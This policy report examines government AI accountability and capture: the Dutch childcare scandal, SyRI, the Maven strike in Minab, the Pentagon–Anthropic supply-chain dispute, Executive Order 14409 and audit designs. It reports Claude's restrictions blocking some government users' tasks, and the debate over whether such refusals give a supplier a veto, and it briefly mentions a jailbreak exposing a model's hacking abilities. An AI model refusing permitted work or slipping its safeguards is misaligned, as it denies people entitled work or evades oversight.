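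From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning risk model trained on past applications for childcare benefit, which staff had marked as correct or incorrect. The model scored applications each month, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that these officials were not told why a score was high, which made the usual difficulties of human review worse.

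One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, because the tax authority did not need nationality to assess the risk of an error. Officials had also used nationality to look for organised fraud.

The size of the debts came from the tax authority's all-or-nothing approach, not from the model. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove she had paid the last €200 of her own share might have to repay all €10,000. Many of the first families affected had come under suspicion because a human fraud team was investigating their childcare agency, not because of a score. A fairer model would have spread the checks more evenly, but the parents it selected would still have faced ruinous demands.

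| Who could have stopped it | What they did |
|---|---|
| The tax authority's own lawyers | One warned in March 2017 that the agency had acted unlawfully; the memo became public in 2020 |
| The National Ombudsman | Recommended compensation for a group of more than 200 families in August 2017; most waited years |
| The highest administrative court | Accepted the all-or-nothing approach for years, then reversed itself in October 2019 |
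| Journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws | Published leaked documents and parents' accounts from 2018 |
| Parliament | Passed the strict law and supported a crackdown on fraud; two members later pressed for answers, and an inquiry reported in December 2020 |
| The data protection authority | Found discrimination in 2020 and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 |

The courts failed parents the longest. Judges could have read the law as allowing proportionate repayments, as they eventually did, but for years they deferred to the tax authority's interpretation. Journalists and the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten did the most to expose what had happened, even though ministers gave incomplete answers. The parliamentary inquiry's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed parliament and the courts as well as the government.

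The cabinet resigned in January 2021, more than three years after the Ombudsman's report. Its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the next election and stayed in office. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case, partly because the tax authority, as an arm of the state, was immune from prosecution.

There is less evidence of capture here than in Australia. Officials withheld information from parliament, but the Ombudsman reached the right conclusion, and the judges seem to have erred independently. The all-or-nothing approach also had wide political support after earlier benefit frauds, so for some years elected politicians got roughly the policy they had asked for.

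### A court that stopped SyRI

A court provided an effective check on another Dutch system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), much sooner. SyRI combined records on work, taxes, housing, benefits and other matters to identify people who might be committing fraud. Agencies used it in particular neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones. Civil liberties groups and a trade union federation sued in 2018, and in February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life.

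The government had refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that fraudsters could adapt to them. It told the court that SyRI did not use deep learning or teach itself. The judges said they could not check this. They accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that a system this intrusive needed enough transparency for someone to verify how it worked and whether it discriminated. The government did not appeal.

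Dutch law let the groups challenge the legislation itself, without first finding a person whom SyRI had wrongly flagged. The government therefore could not end the case by cancelling one person's debt, as the Australian government had tried to do. The court also counted secrecy against the state, whereas the Australian Ombudsman had relied on an official assurance. Still, the case took almost two years, and the ruling did not ban similar systems that had a better legal basis. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law on data sharing, which critics call "Super SyRI".

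### Exemptions for security and policing

A case like the one against SyRI is much harder to bring when a system falls under national security. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes systems that government bodies or anyone else, including private contractors, sell or use "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act would not cover a face recognition system that only an intelligence service uses, but it would if the police also used the system to investigate burglaries.

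The EU AI Act covers policing, but some duties are weaker. For example, police register their systems in a non-public section of the EU database. The Act bans most live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for finding missing people, preventing imminent attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes. A judge or independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency police can start before approval if they request it within 24 hours.

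Some accountability mechanisms do not cover governments' security and defence uses of AI. Bogiatzis-Gibbons points out in *Beyond Individual Accountability* that the EU and Brazilian data protection laws both make exceptions for security, defence and criminal prosecution. The US government's inventory of its AI uses leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

Governments have good reasons for secrecy. An enemy who knows what a targeting system looks for can hide from it or feed it false signals, and a description of the data may expose an informant. Allies may stop sharing intelligence if they expect a court to publish it. These reasons justify keeping details from the public, but not from a judge or inspector with a security clearance. They also don't apply to much of what governments conceal. Australia, for example, hid legal advice about student benefits, which no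 enemy could have exploited.

A government usually decides what counts as national security, though courts can sometimes review that decision. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about phone and internet records, that a government can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security. Nobody yet knows how far judges would apply that reasoning to the AI Act, which explicitly exempts national security uses.

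### Maven and the school in Minab

The US military's Maven programme uses AI to pick out possible targets in satellite images, drone video and other intelligence. Palantir, an American data company, makes its main software. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, but it does not show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people would have been reviewing targets at once.

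One strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. If an old record listed the school as a military building, officers working from paper might have made the same mistake. But if someone had flagged the error and the pace left no time to act on it, the speed that AI made possible would be part of the cause.

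According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. His not knowing is plausible, because a supplier may not be able to see how a military customer uses its model on classified networks, but it also means that Anthropic could not confirm that its model had been used as intended.

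The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. To settle the question, investigators would need to know when someone last updated the record for the building, what Maven displayed, who approved the strike and after how long, and what happened to any warnings. Several bodies could try to get this information:

- Congress can subpoena the Pentagon and both companies. Democrats will control House committees from January, but an administration that refuses can delay a subpoena for years in court.
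- The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate. The defence secretary can halt some inquiries on security grounds, though Congress must be told, and the president can dismiss the inspector general, as Trump did with the previous one in January 2025.
- A judge can order the release of documents under freedom of information law, but American judges usually defer to the military about what must stay classified.
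- The families have little chance of suing in the United States, where the law bars most claims arising from combat.

Nine months of silence does not prove a cover-up, because military investigations are slow and the evidence may be sensitive. But the families in Minab cannot vote in American elections, so they depend on American politicians to demand an answer.

### Proposals for making government AI reviewable

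The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. It also recommended that Australia consider creating a body to audit such systems, and called for a legal duty on department heads to help the Ombudsman. It further recommended publishing tribunal rulings that involve significant points of law, which would have made it much harder for Human Services to ignore Carney's rulings. The Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

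Caputo proposes three changes to American administrative law. An agency that used AI in a decision would have to keep a dossier on the system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, which a court could read alongside the agency's reasons. If a model update in effect changed the rule the agency applies, the agency would have to go through a new legal process, as it would to change a written rule. Courts would defer to an agency because it had properly audited its AI, rather than because of its expertise.

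The dossier would have been useful in Australia, where the finding that 95% of averaged debts differed from manual ones stayed inside the department. But the agency would write the dossier, and somebody would have to decide which updates were important enough to count. Deference to audits is riskier. The Ombudsman's 2017 report was roughly the kind of outside review that might have persuaded a judge to defer, and that deference would have protected an unlawful scheme. Caputo would require audits to meet set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, so the proposal depends on who sets those standards and whether the auditor can get documents the agency wants to hide.

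Other proposals would require approval in advance. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, published during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, argues that human officials restrain a president because they can refuse illegal orders, while an AI system might obey every one. It proposes that Congress ban certain AI in sensitive areas such as criminal investigations, prosecutions and domestic intelligence. To use a system there, the president would have to describe it, its safeguards and its users, and Congress would have to pass a law approving it. A new congressional office, with separate staff for each party, would examine the technology so that members did not have to rely on the administration's experts.

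One objection is that Congress is gridlocked and might block useful systems, or might approve anything when the president's party controls it. The article accepts these concerns as reasonable but argues that automating government without closer oversight would be worse. A more specific weakness is that the article suggests approving "narrow" AI automatically, because such systems seem unlikely to replace officials on a dangerous scale. That rule would probably have let through the Dutch risk model, and Robodebt might not have counted as AI. The article's list of sensitive areas also omits military targeting abroad, though it includes military deployments at home.

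Bogiatzis-Gibbons's proposal would cover all government AI. Citizens should be able to learn that a system exists and what it can do, elected lawmakers should authorise it, and an authority independent of the executive should supervise it. The idea of an independent authority comes from the Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen, who wanted a separate "control" branch of government to watch the others. Australia's Ombudsman was already formally independent, so a new authority would also need the power to obtain documents itself and the willingness to publish conclusions that ministers dislike.

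## Government control over AI companies and their models

Besides buying an AI company's products or fining it, a government can bar it from public contracts or force its models off the market. These powers can protect people. An army should be able to refuse software that an enemy may have tampered with, and somebody should be able to delay a model that would help criminals shut down hospitals. But officials can also use these powers to reward companies that please the president and punish those that criticise him, and they can cite national security for any of these uses.

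Four features help outsiders tell the two uses apart:

- published criteria, so companies know what they must do and outsiders can check whether officials treat rivals alike;
- written reasons for each decision;
- an appeal to someone independent of the officials who made it;
- legislative authority, meaning a law that grants the power for that purpose.

An official may act in good faith in an emergency without any of the four, and some details, such as the questions in a hacking test, have to stay secret. But when all four are missing, a company punished for its opinions has little chance of proving that was the reason.

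### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in California, describes their dispute with the company. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, which Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) describes as weapons that fire without human involvement. Other developers accepted the Pentagon's terms.

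Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the written limits on both uses, and could not see how the military used the model.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the label would imply that Claude is a danger to the military and using the Act would imply that it is essential.

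Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and forbade military contractors "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. In court, government lawyers described a much narrower ban. They said contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

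By then the announcement had led more than 100 business customers to contact Anthropic with worries about working with the company, which feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year.

Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who described Anthropic as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat to national security. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

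### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had acted under two laws, and Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1, 25 September |
| Law | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
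| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Hearing Anthropic only afterwards | Unconstitutional | Lawful, because the matter was urgent |

The rulings differ partly because the two laws are worded differently. Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the narrower definition. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's majority read the broader one so that to "manipulate" a product meant to arrange or control it skilfully, and to "deny" a function meant to decline to grant it. On this reading, Anthropic could manipulate Claude and deny the military a function because it trains Claude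 to refuse some tasks, and its motive was irrelevant. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

Both courts applied the same constitution but disagreed about free speech. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was protected, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, and Lin found that it failed to. Hegseth's announcement had attacked the company's "arrogance" and rhetoric, and Michael's memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Anthropic's limits had also been in place for two years, during which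 the Pentagon gave it a top secret clearance.

The majority in Washington agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had acted because of the rejected contract term, "not based on the company's support for greater governmental regulation". Lin had considered a slightly different question, whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Lin was also reviewing Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which contain the clearest signs of anger, as well as the formal decision.

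The judges also disagreed about the technical risk. The Pentagon had first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. Lin found that the company could not access or change a model once the military had installed it, and that the government had backed away from the claim. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use systems "trapped in amber". This is a fair point, because a test of a new version could miss behaviour introduced in training. But the same risk applies to every supplier, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

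The majority had two reasons specific to Anthropic. Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic said this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to that use.

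Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" appears in a list with words such as "sabotage", so it should cover only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. A company that openly states and enforces its limits is not acting that way. She warned that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade group that filed a brief for Anthropic, notes that her dissent was entirely about the meaning of the law, so it does not endorse Judge Lin's finding of retaliation.

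The two judges in the majority were Trump appointees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Their appointment is weak evidence of loyalty to him, since American judges have long deferred to the military on security. The same panel had refused in April to suspend the designation, partly because the country was at war.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s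 Case Next?*, 2026). The label under the 2018 law stands until the court acts.

If Lin is right, the case meets most of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Congress wrote the narrower law to keep saboteurs out of military systems, but officials used it against a critic and announced their intentions on social media. It is less clear whether the diversion will last, since she set that designation aside. If the majority is right, the Pentagon was only choosing its suppliers. But it could have done that by ending the contract, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The majority answered that contractors also used Claude and that a clean break was quicker than investigating every use.

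### Who should limit military use of AI

The lawsuits concern what the Pentagon may do to a supplier that refuses its terms. They don't settle who should decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The administration holds that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military uses AI. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to an essential supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. The argument is that voters can remove a president but cannot remove Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a commander needs to know before an operation that the software will work, and that a supplier with doubts about the mission could put soldiers in danger.

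Anthropic replied that it was not asking for control over operations. It had declined in advance to sell its product for two purposes, and the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere. This is a good answer to the charge that it wanted a veto, but Michael testified that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if the Pentagon phoned for permission, which would have given the company a say in real time.

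Relying on Anthropic to protect Americans from surveillance is also harder to justify when the Pentagon can turn to other suppliers. If those developers accept "all lawful uses", Anthropic's refusal protects Americans only while the Pentagon finds its model hard to replace.

The phrase "all lawful uses" provides only as much protection as the law does. American agencies have bought people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such records into detailed profiles of millions of people. In a brief to the D.C. Circuit, the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) argued that existing law does not adequately address this.

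The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, thinks Congress should set the limits. A statute would follow a public debate and bind every supplier, and neither a new contract nor a new defence secretary could cancel it. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) argues that dependence on private AI moves policy from Congress into procurement contracts, where the public has no say. This objection applies whether a contract contains Anthropic's limits or none at all.

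Congress has not acted, and The UnPopulist's *Trump Wants to Destroy Anthropic Because It Is Doing Congress' Job* treats Anthropic's limits as a substitute for the missing law. These limits are better than nothing, but they last only as long as Anthropic wants them, and the company had already loosened its other terms for national security customers.

### Executive Order 14409

The government's second kind of power concerns when a developer may release a model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. A hospital can use such a model to repair its systems, and a criminal can use it to break into them. Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* gives the closest account of how its review should work:

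1. The National Security Agency (NSA) tests a model's hacking abilities against classified benchmarks and decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer of a covered model gives the government access to it for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who may use the model early.
4. The developer may then release it more widely, though the order sets no date or conditions for this.

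The order calls the process voluntary and disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It cites no statute that would allow such a requirement. It also doesn't define a trusted partner, and the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) found no rule for what happens if the developer and the government still disagree after 30 days.

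Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used compulsory powers to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the company said it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

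On 26 June, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it limited the release at the government's request, which Sam Altman called "bad news". Officials had approved a broad release by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework the order had called for, but did not publish it. AI companies had seen a draft, while senators had to write to the administration to ask about it. In November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release any information.

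### Security measure or unofficial licence?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system without a law behind it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion. It adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get a licence.

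A government request can work like an order if refusing it is dangerous, because a company can weigh the risk of punishment as it would weigh the risk of a fine. Suppose that delaying a model for 30 days costs its developer $100 million, and that losing federal business and nervous customers would cost $5 billion. On money alone, the developer is better off waiting if it sees more than a 2% chance of punishment. By late June OpenAI had watched Anthropic lose its place at the Pentagon and then its newest models, so it could reasonably have estimated a higher chance. This doesn't show that fear was OpenAI's reason, since it may also have shared the government's concern.

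The security case for the June controls is fairly good. Officials told Axios that they had asked Anthropic to hold the models back and that it had declined. They feared that a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, might give outsiders Fable's hacking abilities. Amazon had apparently reported the jailbreak, and as a large investor in Anthropic it had little reason to want to hurt the company. One official said the government needed time, perhaps a few weeks, to strengthen its own defences, which fits the 19-day ban.

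The restriction on GPT-5.6 is also evidence that the government was not purely retaliating against Anthropic. OpenAI also had to wait, even though it was on much better terms with the administration and its president had given heavily to a committee aligned with Trump. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

A justified intervention can still set a bad precedent. Transformer says government approval for dangerous models may well be necessary, but calls this version arbitrary because it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold. Companies also have few ways to appeal. An informal request gives them nothing to appeal against, and Congress exempted most decisions under the main export control law from ordinary court challenges, though a company can still argue that a decision violated the Constitution.

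The Center for American Progress warns that officials could name the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, as a trusted partner before an election. It says they could also hold back one company's model while a competitor in which the president's family had invested released its own. There is no public evidence that either has happened. But a company that suspected such treatment could not compare its case with a rival's, because the criteria are secret, and the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September did not supply any criteria.

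Commercial capture is possible here too. Under the order, officials design the framework "with AI developers", and no other group has a stated role. Just Security points out that the leading firms could gain from a system that makes them trusted partners and leaves smaller rivals waiting. The Brennan Center cites reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, helped persuade Trump to postpone the order, and dropped his opposition when the review period fell from 90 days to 30. This shows that a well-connected investor could reach the president before the public had seen the text, though it doesn't mean that 30 days is the wrong length.

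The agencies also have limited ability to make independent judgements. The order gives a leading role to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which has lost a third of its staff under Trump. Because it is short of experts, it may have to rely on what developers or their competitors report.

### China's register and approval system

China has a much more formal system of government control. It has two parts, both run by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

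The first is a register of algorithms, which began in March 2022. It covers online services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, such as news feeds and video apps. Within ten working days of launch, a company must file the algorithm's type and purpose and its own report on the algorithm's safety. The public can see the company's name and a short description, while the CAC keeps the detailed report.

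The second part, in force since August 2023, covers generative AI services offered to the public. A public chatbot must join the register and also pass a security assessment. Companies first test their own models, and the tests must cover 31 risks listed in a 2024 technical standard. That standard later became the basis of a national one.

| Group of risks | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content against "core socialist values" | 8 | Calls to overthrow the state or divide the country; terrorism; pornography |
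| Discrimination | 9 | Sex, age, ethnicity, health |
| Commercial wrongs | 5 | Copying protected work, revealing trade secrets |
| Harm to individuals' rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, health |
| Unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate medical information |

The company must write at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other risks. It then tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions.

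The standard includes a further set of questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history. The model may refuse no more than 5% of the set, so a company cannot pass by making its model avoid politics altogether and must instead make it discuss politics in a way the government accepts.

The CAC also does its own testing. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials were asking companies' models large numbers of questions, many about political subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one company told the newspaper that the company's model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services.

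The same laws protect users from companies in ways that American federal law mostly does not. People can turn off personalised recommendations, and platforms may not use data on customers' habits to charge them unfairly different prices. Platforms must also consider delivery workers' pay and hours when software assigns their orders. Under China's privacy law, the warehouse applicant with 58 points could demand an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by software. The approval system would probably not help her, because it covers services offered to the public, not an employer's internal tools.

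China's system does better than the American review process on some of the four features. Its criteria are largely public, and its rules rest on statutes. But officials sometimes give no reasons for their decisions, and the courts that would hear an appeal answer to the Communist Party. Even perfect reasons and independent judges would not make the system neutral, because it requires companies to suppress criticism of the people who run it. The four features can expose officials who bend a rule for political ends, but not a rule written for a political purpose.

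The American order, as written, is very different because its tests concern hacking, not opinions. Trump signed a separate order against "woke AI" in 2025, but it applies to the models that federal agencies buy. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of its release. Nobody has produced evidence of such a demand, though under an unpublished framework, probably only the company and the officials involved would know of one.

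## Designs meant to resist capture, and how well they work

Most designs for resisting capture take a decision away from the party that would gain by controlling it. For example, a company may lose the right to choose its own auditor, or a president may lose the right to delay a product indefinitely. Few researchers have tested such designs rigorously. The best test concerned factory pollution in India.

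### Auditors the company doesn't choose

The Indian state of Gujarat required many highly polluting plants, though not those in the worst category, to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. An auditor could serve a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. But plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, and some audits sold for less than the cost of taking the readings.

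Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with the state's regulator on 473 plants. About half stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
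3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

A 20% chance of a re-check at each plant is a bigger threat than it seems, because the risk grows with every plant where an auditor falsifies readings. An auditor who did so at ten plants would face an 89% chance of at least one re-check, if the re-checks were independent.

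| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| False reports of compliance | 29% | 5% |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from recruiting more honest firms. Average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their emissions most.

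The new system did not end false reporting, since auditors still reported a suspicious number of readings just under the limit. The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

New York's hiring audits are the closest match in AI to Gujarat's plant audits, because there are many employers and a second auditor can repeat the calculation. The city could collect fees from employers, assign auditors at random and have a fifth of the impact ratios recalculated. But Gujarat's regulator could compare each reading with a legal limit and close a plant that exceeded it. New York's law has no pass mark, so more honest audits would put less pressure on employers to change than they did on Gujarat's plants. Auditors would also need records from the developers.

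The design fits frontier models less well. Only a few organisations can test them, and random assignment might send a specialist in biological weapons to test a model for deception. Two competent evaluators can also disagree about whether a model is dangerous, so if a re-check gave a different result, that would not prove the first evaluator had lied. It would be easier to copy the practices of paying evaluators from a central fund and preventing developers from dismissing them.

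The fund and the list of approved auditors would become the new targets for capture. Developers could lobby for a fee too low to pay for a thorough test, and a minister could remove an auditor who had embarrassed the government.

### Inspecting the auditors

After the accounting fraud at Enron, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee auditors, whom companies still choose and pay. The board is a nonprofit corporation that registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work, and can fine or bar them. It replaced a system in which accounting firms reviewed one another. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, appoints the board's members and approves its budget.

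Some evidence suggests that public inspection works better than the old peer review. *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* checked both against several measures of good auditing, such as how likely clients were to have to correct their accounts later. The board's reports distinguished good auditors from poor ones, but the study found no evidence that peer reviews did.

Carcello, Hollingsworth and Mastrolia (2011), in *The effect of PCAOB inspections on Big 4 audit quality*, found that clients of the four largest audit firms showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits after each of the PCAOB's first two inspections. They call this evidence preliminary. The inspections may not explain all of the change, because companies also faced other new rules at the time and executives had just seen what happened to their counterparts at Enron.

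The board has had its own problems with independence. In 2019 the audit firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that it had used stolen lists of the audits the board planned to inspect and revised its paperwork before the inspectors arrived. Former employees of the board who had moved to KPMG helped it get the lists.

The board is also open to political pressure. The SEC can remove its members, and since the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on expert agencies, the president has had much more power over the SEC.

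CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (September 2026) examined a sharp fall in the faults that PCAOB inspectors found at the four largest audit firms. It put the odds of a chance result at one in 14,000. The article gives reasons to doubt that better auditing explains the fall, including that the PCAOB had not publicised this improvement as it had the previous year's. But better audits and softer inspections would both reduce the number of recorded faults, so that number alone cannot show which caused the fall. The same problem would affect the similar inspectorate that Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier AI auditors, unless it published its methods and let outsiders repeat some inspections.

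### Giving a campaign group the regulator's powers

Regulators often achieve more by cooperating with companies than by threatening them, because a developer that expects fair treatment is more likely to admit a fault early. But officials who cooperate closely with a company are also easier for it to capture. Ayres and Braithwaite (1991), in *Tripartism*, point out that the usual remedies, such as rotating officials and limiting their discretion, also make cooperation harder. They propose keeping the cooperation and adding a public-interest group with the right to:

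- see everything the regulator sees;
- take part when the regulator and the company negotiate;
- sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

Suppose the developer of the warehouse's software would save $1 million by not correcting its bias against women, and could win over the regulator with $100,000 of consultancy work. Capturing the regulator would gain it $900,000. Now suppose a jobseekers' union can read the regulator's file and has a 50% chance of winning a case that would cost the developer $3 million. The expected loss of $1.5 million exceeds the gain, so capturing the regulator is not worthwhile unless the developer can also capture the union.

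A company might win over a union with a donation or a seat on an advisory board. Ayres and Braithwaite would therefore let other groups compete for the union's role, so that a union that stopped criticizing the company could lose it. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* replies that they still underestimate the subtle ways interest groups exert influence. The objection applies to AI, where companies fund some of the campaign groups that might take the role. A group can also be too hostile to bargain, perhaps because conflict attracts donations.

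*Empowering Stakeholders* concludes that such arrangements work only under narrow conditions, including a local issue and groups willing to cooperate. A city's rules on hiring software might meet these conditions, but a frontier model with users in a hundred countries would not, and it is hard to say which group should speak for those users.

American states have used a milder version since the 1970s, when many began paying for consumer advocates in hearings on electricity and telephone prices. The EU has adopted part of the idea for AI. Approved consumer organisations can bring group actions over breaches of the AI Act, but they do not get the regulator's files or a place in its negotiations. They may also be unable to bring an action for a rejected jobseeker, who might not count as a consumer.

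### Self-regulation under a public supervisor

The most prominent American proposal of 2026 would give more power to the industry. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokers fund and the SEC supervises. According to Lawfare, such a body can make minor rule changes immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Bigger changes first need public comment and approval, which often takes a few months. The body can fine or permanently ban a member, who can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

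Thomas proposed a FINRA for frontier AI in April, and Google adopted the idea in June (Thomas, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, 2026). On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a Frontier AI Standards Body on the same model (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Within a week, Claims Journal reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with help from industry (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Congress has not created such a regulator.

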